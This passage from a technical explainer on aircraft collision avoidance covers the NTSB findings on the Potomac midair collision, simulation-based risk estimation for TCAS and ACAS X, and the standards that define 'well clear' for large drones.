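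After the traffic advisory, the crew could only look for the other aircraft, because FAA guidance that the airline had adopted prohibited them from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone (NTSB, 2026). The flight recorders indicate that they noticed the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew showed no sign of knowing that a collision was coming. From each aircraft, the other appeared close to or in front of city lights. Seeing another aircraft in time is difficult even by day. The NTSB cites modelling in which a pilot without any alert, closing on another aircraft at 120 knots, does not reach an 85% chance of having seen it until 12 seconds before the collision.

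The 900-foot limit has a history much like that of the reversal rules. In the 1980s, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off were triggering resolution advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Engineers solved this by blocking advisories at low altitude, which was sensible at the time. Later transponders could report whether an aircraft was on the ground, which made it possible to filter out much of this traffic directly, but nobody adjusted the limits, and they were still in force in 2025.

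In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB pointed to failures by the FAA and the Army in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management, so the accident should not be blamed on old software. A helicopter route ran close to a runway's approach path, and controllers had come to rely on pilots to keep helicopters and planes apart by eye. Collision avoidance was the last layer of protection, and most of it was switched off at that height.

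ACAS Xa would not have changed this by itself. It inherited the altitude limits below which TCAS issues no resolution advisories, so it would not have issued one either. Tuning the rest of its optimised logic would not have changed those limits. When investigators simulated the accident with ACAS Xa on the jet, the traffic advisory came 8 seconds earlier. Lowering the limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet helped most in these simulations, reducing the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90%.

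Investigators also simulated the Black Hawk with a developmental version of ACAS Xr, the helicopter variant, and left the jet's TCAS unchanged. The risk fell by more than half. Both results come from simulations of a single accident, so they do not measure the benefit across all traffic. Lower limits could also bring back some of the nuisance alerts that the old ones suppressed, when pilots are busiest.

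The NTSB's recommendations reflect that uncertainty. In a February 2026 letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asked for ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry collision avoidance equipment and for its retrofit to existing ones. For the altitude limits, it asked only for a study of whether they could be lowered safely, and for a compulsory retrofit if they can. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS Xr on all rotorcraft in Class B airspace, the controlled airspace around the busiest US airports, once a standard for it exists. In January 2026 that standard was still a draft, and its developers had not decided whether alerts should stop at 100 or 200 feet above the ground.

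## Measuring collision risk in simulated encounters

The case for replacing TCAS with ACAS X rests mostly on simulation, and so do the NTSB's estimates of how other equipment would have performed over the Potomac. Engineers rely on simulation because near mid-air collisions are too rare to wait for, and staging them with real aircraft would endanger the crews. But replaying one accident tests a system only against that accident. To estimate a risk ratio, analysts need a very large number of encounters that resemble the ones aircraft will have, in roughly the right proportions. They get these from an encounter model, a statistical model fitted to recorded or expected traffic.

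### Building an encounter model

The encounter models that engineers used to test TCAS from the 1980s onwards drew mainly on radar data. Before the development of ACAS X, Lincoln Laboratory rebuilt them on a firmer statistical basis, using nine months of radar tracks that covered much of the continental United States. Katz and colleagues describe how analysts search the tracks for encounters, extract variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate, and fit a probability distribution to all the variables together. Aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude, so a model that drew altitude and speed independently would produce unrealistic encounters, such as airliners flying at 400 knots just above rooftop height.

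The models represent these dependencies with Bayesian networks. Each variable in a Bayesian network has a table of probabilities for its possible values, given each combination of values of the variables it depends on. An encounter model usually has two networks, one for the starting state and a "dynamic" one for changes over time.

*Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models at Low Altitudes* (Underhill and Weinert, 2021) lists the variables in Lincoln Laboratory's models. To generate a flight, the software might draw a class of airspace, then an altitude band that is likely in that class (say 500 to 1,200 feet), then a speed that is likely at that altitude. It also draws a starting acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. The dynamic network then supplies the probabilities of those three variables' values one second later, given the present values. Repeating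 that step 180 times produces a three-minute flight. The model treats every value within a band as equally likely, so it can't distinguish traffic clustered at 600 feet from traffic clustered at 1,000 feet.

Two kinds of model generate the pairs of flights used in simulated encounters. Correlated models generate both flights jointly. They represent aircraft with transponders that are in contact with air traffic control, whose tracks can depend on each other because a controller may stop one aircraft's climb to let another pass. Uncorrelated models represent aircraft flying under visual flight rules without coordination from the ground. The software generates the two flights independently and then places them so that they meet. Researchers have built uncorrelated models for small drones, air ambulance helicopters, gliders, balloons and airships, among others.

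### Flying every encounter twice

The encounter model describes only how the aircraft would fly if nobody intervened. The simulator adds models of the sensors, the collision avoidance system, the pilot's response and the aircraft's motion, and runs them in a loop, typically once per simulated second. The sensor model produces measurements, the collision avoidance system turns them into an advisory, the pilot model responds after a delay, and the aircraft's new position changes the next measurement.

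Analysts run each encounter once without the system and once with it, from the same starting state. This pairing lets them divide the NMACs that remain into two groups. An unresolved NMAC is one that would have happened anyway and that the system failed to prevent. An induced NMAC happens only because the system intervened. The risk ratio is the sum of two parts:

risk ratio = (unresolved NMACs ÷ NMACs without the system) + (induced NMACs ÷ NMACs without the system)

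In the earlier example, there were 20,000 NMACs without the system and 2,500 with it. Suppose that 2,100 of the 2,500 also appear among the original 20,000. The unresolved part of the risk ratio is then 2,100 ÷ 20,000 = 0.105 and the induced part is 400 ÷ 20,000 = 0.02, for a total of 0.125. A system with 500 unresolved and 2,000 induced NMACs would have the same risk ratio but would be much harder to defend, since it would have caused four out of five of the remaining near misses.

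*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes an encounter that a prototype of ACAS X made worse. Two aircraft were closing vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but at those speeds they crossed in altitude before the pilots' responses could take effect. ACAS X then strengthened its advisories in the original directions, which now pointed the aircraft back towards each other. In a parallel run with TCAS, the system issued no resolution advisory and the aircraft missed each other.

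### How many runs are enough

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an NMAC is direct Monte Carlo simulation, which means drawing encounters at random from the model and counting. If each of *N* independent runs ends in an NMAC with probability *p*, the estimate is the number of NMACs divided by *N*, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error *e*. Solving for *N* gives

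N = (1 − p) / (p e²) ≈ 1 / (p e²)

when *p* is small. For a probability of one in a billion and a relative error of 10%, *N* is 1 ÷ (10⁻⁹ × 0.01), or 100 billion runs. That many runs would produce about 100 NMACs, and it is always the number of NMACs that determines the precision. A mere billion runs would produce one on average, and with a probability of 37% would produce none at all.

Simulating 100 billion encounters takes too much computing time to be practical. *Including intent in detect-and-avoid systems for remotely piloted aircraft systems* (Stroeve and Kroon, 2025) reports that one ten-minute encounter with ACAS Xu took 0.094 seconds to simulate on a PC. At that speed, 100 billion would take about 300 years.

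Encounter models avoid most of this computation by starting each simulation when two aircraft are already close. Lee and colleagues reproduce results from Lincoln Laboratory in which the probability of an NMAC per encounter was about 2 in 10,000, even with a collision avoidance system. At that rate, half a million runs give an estimate with a 10% error. The laboratory ran nearly six million encounters from its correlated model, and NMACs were 20% less frequent with ACAS X than with TCAS. The reduction was 17% on a second set of 75 million encounters and 54% on a third set of 100,000.

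Those three figures can't differ by chance alone. If every encounter counted equally, even the smallest set contained nearly 1,900 NMACs with ACAS X, so the sampling error is around 2%. The improvement depends on which encounters the analysts chose, and more runs of the same set would only make that set's estimate more precise.

### Importance sampling

When NMACs are still too rare, analysts can use importance sampling, which generates more of the dangerous encounters and corrects for it afterwards. The simulator draws encounters from another distribution *q(x)* instead of the true distribution *p(x)*, and gives each one the weight *p(x)/q(x)*. Adding the weights of the runs that end in an NMAC and dividing by the total number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the true probability, provided that *q* can produce every encounter that leads to an NMAC.

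For example, suppose NMACs happen only when the intruder turns late, which it does in one encounter in 1,000, and one late turn in ten ends in an NMAC. The true probability is 1 in 10,000, so direct simulation needs a million runs for a 10% error. If the simulation instead makes the intruder turn late in half of the runs, each run with a late turn gets the weight 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. In 2,000 runs there will be about 1,000 late turns and 100 NMACs, giving an estimate of 100 × 0.002 ÷ 2,000 = 0.0001. This matches the true probability, with about the same error as direct simulation but 1/500 as many runs.

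The method works this well only if the analysts have correctly guessed which encounters are dangerous. If they make the intruder turn in 999 runs out of 1,000, NMACs without a turn will rarely appear. Until one does, the estimate will look stable but be too low. That NMAC will then have a weight of about 999 and raise the estimate sharply.

The cross-entropy method adjusts the sampling distribution in steps instead of relying on a guess. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* describes it as repeatedly fitting the distribution to "elite" samples. In a collision study, these would be the encounters with the smallest miss distances. If late turns are more common among them than in the whole batch, the next batch contains more late turns. This repeats until near mid-air collisions (NMACs) are frequent. The method can still converge on one kind of failure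 and miss another that didn't appear in the early batches.

Such an estimate is hard to check because the true value is unknown in the cases where the method is most useful. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) compares its estimators with a reference value from 10 million direct runs on four example problems. By the formula above, 10 million runs give an error of 10% or less only when the probability is at least 1 in 100,000. For rarer events, confidence in the method has to come from its results on problems where failures are common enough to estimate directly.

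### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail, rather than estimating how often it fails. Lee and colleagues developed it and used it on ACAS X prototypes as members of the validation team. They treat testing as the same type of decision problem that ACAS X solves, but with the opposite goal. At each step, the tester chooses the random disturbances, which in this study were how the pilots flew when not following an advisory. A run that ends in an NMAC receives a large reward, while one that ends safely receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which guides the search from near failures towards real ones. Each step also adds the logarithm of its probability to the reward. These logarithms sum to the log probability of the whole sequence, so among sequences that end in an NMAC, the most probable one scores highest.

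The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many sequences and explores the promising ones more. It controls the simulation only through the seeds of the random number generator, so it works without access to the system's internals. This mattered because the FAA had supplied ACAS X as compiled software.

The search found 18 NMACs in 100 two-aircraft encounters with perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after a fixed delay. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so a pilot told to climb started from below the intruder. Others required an aircraft to dive suddenly towards the other or manoeuvre aggressively against the advisory. The team thought such behaviour was even rarer in reality than in the model, partly because the simulation left out the traffic advisories that normally warn pilots beforehand. Making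 ACAS X respond earlier to possible sudden manoeuvres would have increased its alert rate, and the team thought the cases were too rare to justify that.

A search of 100 three-aircraft encounters found 25 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and revealed a more serious problem. Aircraft coordinate their advisories in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others go around it. In these cases, all three received the same advisory and held the same vertical rate until an NMAC occurred. The developers already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

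The search was designed to cause collisions, so its find rate of 18% is not a collision probability. An unsuccessful search also doesn't show that an encounter is safe, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the search may have missed an NMAC that was reachable from that starting point. Ruling out failures altogether requires formal proof, which requires a simpler model of the aircraft and their surroundings.

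The team also ran two simulators side by side, looking for encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. In 2,700 encounters, the search found 28 such sequences from 10 starting points. When the team searched for encounters in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not, it found 39 sequences from 22 starting points. The Monte Carlo comparisons also favored ACAS X, but the individual cases were more useful to designers. Some showed the drawback of ACAS X alerting later than TCAS, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Katz and colleagues note that others have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management systems, self-driving cars and large language models.

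### What flight tests add

Flight tests can't measure a risk ratio. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns during development. Even if these had been a random sample of real encounters and none had ended in an NMAC, the 95% upper limit on the NMAC probability would have been about 1% (roughly 3/*N* for *N* trials with no failures). The encounters were also far from random, since the test pilots flew only geometries in which they could keep a safe distance throughout.

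Engineers used the flight tests to check the simulator, comparing the recorded flights with the simulated ones and correcting their models. The tests also exposed several performance problems and let pilots comment on the alerts.

Operational evaluation came later, with airline-type line pilots using the system on unscripted flights in ordinary traffic. For ACAS Xa, it lasted nine months and covered flights across the United States. Katz and colleagues report that it led to changes in the traffic advisory logic and further adjustments to the tracking software, neither of which years of simulation had shown to be necessary. The equivalent programme for TCAS had revealed surveillance problems and led to several changes to the alerts, including a higher altitude limit for low-level alerting.

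Data collection continues after a system enters service. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory, it broadcasts a report describing the advisory and the intruder. Researchers and regulators can collect these reports to learn how the system behaves in traffic that nobody thought to simulate, but the reports become available only after the system is in use on aircraft carrying passengers.

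### When the traffic changes

A model fitted to past traffic may not represent the traffic that a new aircraft will meet. Lincoln Laboratory's radar-based models did not extend below 500 feet above the ground, where radar positions were too uncertain, but small drones mostly fly below that height. From 2018 the laboratory built new models from ADS-B broadcasts collected by the OpenSky Network, whose volunteers operate ground receivers. These models extend down to 50 feet and cover single-engine aeroplanes, multi-engine aeroplanes and helicopters separately.

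Underhill and Weinert generated a million flights from each model and measured how often two models produced values in the same bands. The old radar model for visual flight and the new helicopter model overlapped by only 50% for the combination of altitude and airspace class. More than half of the helicopter flights started between 500 and 1,200 feet, compared with less than a quarter in any other model. Helicopters fly in different places from light aeroplanes but manoeuvre much like them, with overlaps of 88% for acceleration, 93% for vertical rate and 95% for turn rate. Before 2018, most simulations with uncorrelated traffic used the single radar model, which Underhill and Weinert consider probably insufficient at low altitude.

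Non-cooperative aircraft are the hardest for a drone to detect, and their simulated behaviour has the least direct support, because aircraft that don't broadcast never enter the ADS-B data. Underhill and Weinert use cooperative aircraft in their place. An earlier study had compared the radar model with tracks of aircraft without transponders and found it a reasonable substitute. The new single-engine model closely resembles the radar model, so it should be a reasonable substitute too. The argument is weaker for helicopters, because it rests on a lack of evidence that they manoeuvre very differently from single-engine aeroplanes. Underhill and Weinert have least confidence in the multi-engine model.

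The first low-altitude models also excluded aircraft taking off, landing or flying in the circuit around an airport, so Weinert and colleagues assembled a new set of ADS-B tracks from within eight nautical miles of US airports and below 3,000 feet. They did this for an RTCA committee writing requirements for drones that use airports.

Drones were not routinely flying beyond visual line of sight, so there was no past traffic from which to model encounters between two drones. Weinert (2019), in *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data*, used maps instead. Drones that inspect power lines, pipelines and railways will fly along them, so two drones could meet where two of these features come close together. Weinert compared about 2.7 trillion pairs of points across 15 states and Puerto Rico. The weighted average distance from a point on one feature to the nearest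 point on another was 1.7 nautical miles in Rhode Island and 10.7 in Nevada. The method provides plausible geometries for simulating inspection flights, but does not estimate how often drones will fly them, and delivery drones would follow different routes.

### The remote pilot in the loop

A simulation of a large drone needs a model of the remote pilot, who has more to do than an airline pilot responding to TCAS. ACAS Xu gives resolution advisories in two dimensions. Starting a few minutes before closest approach, it also shows ranges of headings and vertical rates that the pilot should avoid to stay well clear. The pilot has to choose a manoeuvre outside those ranges, perhaps get a controller's approval, and keep adjusting as the ranges change.

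Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, examined how much assumptions about the pilot affect the results. They used CAVEAT (the Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool), a simulator developed for Eurocontrol that runs the actual ACAS software with models of sensors, data links and pilots. Their pilot model has 26 adjustable parameters, or 40 if delays and choices vary at random.

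Researchers simulated 72 encounters between two drones at 8,000 feet, both carrying ACAS Xu and on course for an exact collision. The encounters combined two speeds, four crossing angles and nine pairs of vertical rates. They repeated each encounter under 15 assumptions about the pilots, once with perfect sensors and ten times with sensor errors. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the drones failed to stay well clear by RTCA's numerical definition. The longer delay includes 10 seconds for talking to a controller.

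| What both pilots follow | Usual delay | Perfect sensors | Sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-clear guidance, both dimensions | 4.5 s | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Well-clear guidance, both dimensions | 14.5 s | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Well-clear guidance, vertical only | 4.5 s | 12.5% | 4.6% |
| Well-clear guidance, vertical only | 14.5 s | 23.6% | 13.5% |
| Well-clear guidance, horizontal only | 4.5 s | 16.7% | 13.8% |
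| Well-clear guidance, horizontal only | 14.5 s | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| Resolution advisories only, both dimensions | 4.5 s | 75.0% | 69.4% |

With the same software and encounters, different assumptions about the pilot changed the failure rate by a factor of ten, even excluding pilots who ignored the guidance and waited for a resolution advisory. With perfect sensors, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) occurred only when pilots had the longer delay and followed the well-clear guidance alone. Following resolution advisories as well prevented all of them.

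Surprisingly, sensor errors mostly improved the results in the table. One encounter shows how this can happen. Two drones at the same speed converge at 45 degrees, one climbing and the other descending. Each turns away, turns back once its original course is allowed again, and triggers new guidance. With the longer delay they eventually cross safely, but with the shorter one they keep weaving beside each other until the simulation ends, flying a combined 53,400 extra feet. The researchers call this livelock, a computer science term for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks. Small sensor errors broke the pattern in seven runs out of ten.

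A real pilot would probably notice the weaving and do something else, and a controller might step in. The simulated pilots also didn't follow right-of-way rules, which in some encounters would have made only one drone manoeuvre. Stroeve and colleagues accept these limits, but they cite trials in which people flew simulated drones with an early version of ACAS Xu. Some of those pilots lost well clear by returning to their route too soon, which is how the livelock begins. The pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond to well-clear guidance, including coordination with controllers, which is closer to the longer delay. They followed 94% of initial horizontal advisories but less than half of those from the fourth update onwards.

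The developers of ACAS Xu had earlier reported a loss of well clear in about 10% of a large set of encounters, but did not describe their pilot model. The results in the table suggest that a mediocre system with an attentive pilot could produce the same rate as a good system with a slow pilot. Stroeve and colleagues therefore ask that validation reports state all pilot model settings.

### ACAS Xu compared with systems that share routes

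Like other current DAA systems, ACAS Xu has no information about where either aircraft is going. Stroeve and Kroon attribute the livelock to this. They tested an alternative in which drones share their planned routes once a conflict appears, and the A* route-planning algorithm then finds new routes, balancing extra distance against the risk of conflict.

*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared a second alternative, model predictive control, with the same ACAS Xu results. The software plans a sequence of turns for the next two minutes, carries out the first second of it, and plans again. It looks for the plan with the lowest score, which includes distance from the intended route, changes in turn rate, and a penalty for coming within 1.8 nautical miles of the other aircraft.

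Response delay is a problem for any such controller because commands reach the aircraft late. With a 12-second delay, a simple controller carries out the first turn of a plan made 12 seconds earlier, for a situation that has since changed. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues instead apply the part of the old plan meant for the present moment, which reduced the oscillations in their simulations.

Both studies used eight encounters between two drones at the same height, combining four crossing angles with two speeds and again starting on an exact collision course. The delay was 1 second for an automatic response, 4 seconds for a quick pilot and 12 seconds for a slow one, and in further runs it varied at random. The table shows the percentage of runs with a loss of well clear and the average extra distance the pair flew, for runs with fixed delays and sensor errors.

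| Drones with the system | Delay | ACAS Xu | A* planner | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 s | 27.0%, 5.0 km | 0%, 0.9 km | 12.5%, 2.2 km |
| One | 4 s | 29.3%, 5.3 km | 0%, 0.9 km | 0%, 2.3 km |
| One | 12 s | 50.6%, 6.2 km | 0%, 1.0 km | 12.5%, 2.7 km |
| Both | 1 s | 13.5%, 12.9 km | 0%, 1.0 km | 0%, 1.8 km |
| Both | 4 s | 14.8%, 12.2 km | 0%, 1.0 km | 0%, 1.9 km |
| Both | 12 s | 38.0%, 10.2 km | 0%, 1.0 km | 0%, 2.7 km |

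The large gap in extra distance is good evidence that livelock is a weakness of the guidance and that sharing routes can fix it. The table is much weaker evidence about which system is safer. The simulated pilots ignored ACAS Xu's resolution advisories and followed only its horizontal well-clear guidance, which performed far worse in the 2024 study than combined horizontal and vertical guidance. The alternatives also had information that an intruder without a data link would not supply.

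Predictive control had no NMACs in any setting, while ACAS Xu had them in up to 0.375% of the runs with sensor errors. But the ACAS Xu figures come from 100 runs per encounter, and those for predictive control from only 10. Zero NMACs in 80 runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%, so the simulations can't show an advantage on this measure. (Bahari Kordabad and colleagues' table also gives ACAS Xu an NMAC rate of 29.25% in one setting. This appears to be a copying error, since Stroeve and Kroon's original table has zero there.)

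### From a ratio to a rate

Turning a risk ratio into an absolute rate also requires knowing how often encounters happen, since the number of NMACs per flight hour is a product of three terms:

NMACs per hour = encounters per hour × probability of an NMAC per encounter without the system × risk ratio

A drone with a lower risk ratio can still have more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per flight hour if it has encounters more often. For example, if 1% of encounters would end in an NMAC without a detect and avoid system, a drone with a risk ratio of 0.125 and an encounter every 100 hours has one NMAC per 80,000 hours. A second drone with a ratio of 0.5 and an encounter every 10,000 hours has one per 2 million hours, so the first drone is 25 times more likely to have an NMAC in a given hour.

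Lincoln Laboratory's encounter models can't be used to estimate how often encounters occur. Underhill and Weinert state that the models contain no information about traffic density or how often aircraft behave in a given way in a given region, and they refer readers to a separate traffic-density database. ADS-B counts alone would underestimate traffic at low altitude, where reception varies widely and some aircraft don't broadcast.

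The missing traffic data can also make the risk ratio uncertain, because the ratio depends on the mix of aircraft a drone encounters. Suppose a system has a ratio of 0.1 against light aeroplanes and 0.4 against helicopters. If each type accounts for half of the NMACs that would occur without the system, the combined ratio is 0.25. If helicopters account for nine-tenths, as they might near a hospital helipad, it is 0.37. Without data on traffic density and surveillance coverage, Underhill and Weinert find it hard to justify giving one model more weight than another. They recommend that a system for small drones meet the required performance against each type of aircraft separately.

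## Putting numbers on "well clear": standards for large drones since 2013

Researchers needed a numerical boundary to count how often drones with ACAS Xu lost well clear, but the US flight rules do not provide one. They took the boundary from RTCA, whose committee SC-228 has written standards since 2013 for drones over 55 pounds that fly under instrument flight rules. It also determines when the remote pilot gets an alert and how far away the drone's radar must detect other aircraft, and therefore how big a drone must be to carry the radar.

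### Choosing a boundary

An FAA-sponsored workshop had already described well clear as a distance at which neither aircraft would normally start a collision avoidance manoeuvre, the layer of protection below it. Johnson, Mueller and Santiago (2015), in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria for Encounters*, list further aims. The boundary should be large enough that a drone does not set off TCAS in an airliner, cause controllers to issue traffic alerts or alarm a pilot who sees it, but small enough that drones do not keep leaving their routes and disrupting other traffic.

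A research panel working for several US agencies expressed these aims as the probability of an NMAC if two aircraft cross the boundary and neither reacts. The panel adjusted the thresholds of two candidates until this probability was 1.5% for both. Johnson and colleagues compared these two with a third, which has a lower vertical threshold.

| Candidate | Time threshold | Horizontal distance | Vertical condition |
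|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 s | 6,000 ft | within 475 ft, or at the same altitude within 20 s |
| B | 35 s | 4,000 ft | within 700 ft |
| C | 35 s | 4,000 ft | within 450 ft |

Controllers normally accept 500 feet of vertical separation between an aircraft flying under visual rules and one flying under instrument rules, so under Candidate B a drone could lose well clear in a position its controller considered acceptable. Candidate C avoids this problem, and SC-228 adopted its thresholds.

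*Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019), a Lincoln Laboratory presentation, gives different risk figures. The panel required the probability of an NMAC, given a violation, to be below 5%, and the adopted definition achieved 2.2%. The lower vertical threshold probably explains most of the gap between 1.5% and 2.2%. If altitude differences are spread evenly, lowering the threshold from 700 to 450 feet removes more than a third of the violations but none of the NMACs, which require a difference of less than 100 feet. The probability therefore rises to 1.5% × 700 ÷ 450, or about 2.3%.

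The other major consideration was how often a drone just outside the boundary would trigger TCAS in the other aircraft. The committee replaced a pilot's judgement of comfort with limits on collision risk and interference with existing equipment, both of which can be measured in simulation.

### The definition for cooperative aircraft

RTCA published the result in May 2017 as DO-365, a standard of 838 pages according to GlobalSpec. Davies and Wu (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, set out the mathematics. Two aircraft lose well clear when three conditions hold at the same moment:

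- their altitudes differ by less than 450 feet;
- at their present velocities, they would pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally;
- a time-like measure, modified tau, is below 35 seconds.

For a horizontal range *r* and a distance *D* of 4,000 feet,

modified tau = (r² − D²) ÷ (r × closing speed)

when *r* is greater than *D*. Once the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other, modified tau is zero.

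Range divided by closing speed would be a simpler measure, but it fails when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft side by side, 1,000 feet apart and closing at 5 feet per second, have 200 seconds left by that measure, although a turn by either could bring them together much sooner. Setting modified tau to zero inside *D* solves this problem, and TCAS already used the same method. The condition on predicted miss distance addresses the opposite problem, a fast aircraft that is approaching but will pass far to one side.

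Take two aircraft meeting head-on, 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots. The range is 18,228 feet and the closing speed is 506 feet per second, so

modified tau = (18,228² − 4,000²) ÷ (18,228 × 506) ≈ 34.3 seconds

This is below 35, so the aircraft have lost well clear if the other two conditions also hold. If the predicted miss distance is 5,000 feet, or the altitudes differ by 500 feet, they are still well clear.

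The boundary's shape depends on how the two aircraft are moving. In a head-on encounter, it lies about 3.1 nautical miles away at a closing speed of 300 knots and 1.3 nautical miles away at 100 knots. If the aircraft are not closing, it shrinks to 4,000 feet (0.66 nautical miles).

*A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) traces DO-365's 35-second value to TCAS, which uses it only at its highest sensitivity level and uses shorter times at low altitude. DO-365 uses 35 seconds at every altitude, which keeps the algorithm simple but may cause more nuisance alerts near the ground.

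The 4,000-foot distance in the formula, *D*, has to equal the 4,000-foot threshold for the predicted miss. Davies and Wu cite a 2016 formal analysis of the definition by César Muñoz and Anthony Narkawicz, which showed that a mismatch can switch an alert on and off even when both aircraft fly straight. Suppose *D* were 2,000 feet, and an intruder with a relative speed of 100 knots were going to pass 3,000 feet away. Near the closest point, the closing speed drops towards zero but r² − D² does not, so modified tau starts to rise again. It would go back above the 35-second threshold about six seconds before the closest approach, and the aircraft would count as well clear again just before they were closest. The analysis proves that equal distances prevent this for every pair of straight paths, which simulations could not establish, however many were run. However, it covers only the definition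 and assumes exact positions and velocities.

### A smaller volume for silent aircraft

The committee had made the volume large partly to avoid setting off TCAS in other aircraft. A non-cooperative aircraft has no working transponder and so no TCAS to set off, so there is less reason for such a large margin. The margin was also hard to meet, because a drone has to find non-cooperative aircraft with its own radar, and a radar with enough range for the 2017 definition weighed more than 50 pounds. Many drones between 55 pounds and a few thousand pounds could not carry it.

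Serres compared four smaller volumes with the original in a million simulated encounters between slow drones and non-cooperative aircraft. All five had a vertical threshold of 450 feet. The loss ratio in the table is the risk ratio's equivalent for losses of well clear.

| Horizontal distance | Time threshold | Risk ratio | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| 2,200 ft | none | 0.021 | 0.09 |
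| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 0.016 | 0.12 |
| 4,000 ft (original) | 35 s | 0.028 | 0.12 |

The differences in risk ratio were not statistically significant, but limiting radar range to 2 nautical miles made results much worse for the two largest volumes and barely changed them for the other three. SC-228 chose a flat disc around the drone, 2,200 feet by 450 feet, with no time threshold. *An examination of two non-cooperative detect and avoid well clear definitions* (2020) describes a NASA simulation in which the disc also gave active-duty drone pilots more alerting time than a rival definition.

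"Well clear" now describes very different margins for cooperative and non-cooperative aircraft. In the head-on case at 300 knots, a drone loses well clear about 37 seconds before colliding with a cooperative aircraft, but only about 4 seconds before colliding with a non-cooperative one, which is far too late to turn. The disc can therefore protect a fast drone only if the alerts come long before the boundary. Serres's simulations assumed perfect sensors and drones flying at no more than about 100 knots, and she warned that the results might not apply to faster ones.

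Airports need separate thresholds too, because aircraft converge on the same runways and many ordinary passes would count as failures under the en-route volume. The 2017 standard excluded flights in the traffic pattern around an airport. Riedel reports that later revisions added terminal operations, with their own alerting tables. The smallest volume in Serres's comparison, 1,500 feet with a 15-second threshold, was first proposed for terminal areas.

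### When to alert

DO-365 has three kinds of alert for the remote pilot. A corrective alert, shown in yellow, means the drone will lose well clear unless it manoeuvres, but the pilot has time to talk to a controller first. A warning alert, shown in red, means the pilot should manoeuvre immediately. A preventive alert, also yellow, marks aircraft passing 450 to 700 feet above or below, which need only the pilot's attention.

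The standard divides encounters into zones that determine when an alert is required, but it doesn't specify how software should decide to issue one. The system must have issued an alert by the time an intruder enters the hazard zone. It must not alert if the intruder stays in the non-hazard zone, where any alert counts as a nuisance. Between the two zones, the designer may choose whether the system alerts. On average, corrective alerts must come at least 55 seconds before the intruder enters the hazard zone, and warnings at least 25 seconds before. Manufacturers test their systems on a set of encounters in an appendix to the standard.

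Unlike RTCA's standard, EUROCAE's ED-271 has no red alert for remaining well clear, because ICAO's guidance reserves that level of urgency for collision avoidance. For intruders that do not report having collision avoidance equipment, its well clear volume is a flattened spheroid extending half a nautical mile (3,038 feet) horizontally and 500 feet vertically. The volume may be larger if the intruder reports such equipment, whereas RTCA's thresholds depend on how the drone detects the intruder. The two standards therefore define "well clear" with different sizes, shapes and conditions, and the original rule does not settle which definition is right.

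### DAIDALUS

NASA wrote DAIDALUS (Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems), an open-source reference implementation for DO-365. It shows one way to meet the requirements, and researchers can use it to test them. Manufacturers may use it, adapt it or write their own software.

DAIDALUS projects the intruder forward in a straight line for up to 180 seconds and calculates when it will enter an alert volume, which is slightly larger than the well clear volume to allow for errors. In the configuration Davies and Wu used, the volume extended 1 nautical mile horizontally, and DAIDALUS issued a corrective alert 60 seconds before entry and a warning 30 seconds before.

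DAIDALUS then simulates a turn to each heading the drone can reach, checks whether the drone would lose well clear, and marks the result on the pilot's display. If an intruder is converging from the right, headings from 350 to 040 degrees might appear as a coloured band to avoid, with all other headings open. DAIDALUS produces similar bands for altitude, climb rate and airspeed. The pilot chooses among the open values, whereas a TCAS resolution advisory leaves no choice.

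When the bands cover every possible manoeuvre, the drone will lose well clear whatever it does. DAIDALUS then shows recovery bands, the manoeuvres that would restore well clear soonest.

### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu combines remaining well clear with collision avoidance in one system. Its standard, DO-386, prescribes everything from the software that tracks intruders to the alerts. ACAS Xu uses transponder replies, ADS-B and radar, and a single advisory may combine a turn with a climb or descent. A drone could use the system's outputs to carry out an advisory automatically, but the standard does not cover automatic manoeuvring.

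Like the version for airliners, the logic uses tables of costs calculated in advance, but its tables are much larger, at 5 gigabytes according to Stroeve and Kroon. ACAS Xu also uses the tables to produce its well clear guidance. It predicts the result of each heading and marks the headings that would raise the risk of collision too much within the alert times. DAIDALUS instead checks the well clear boundary directly, without using collision probabilities.

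### Seven encounters over California

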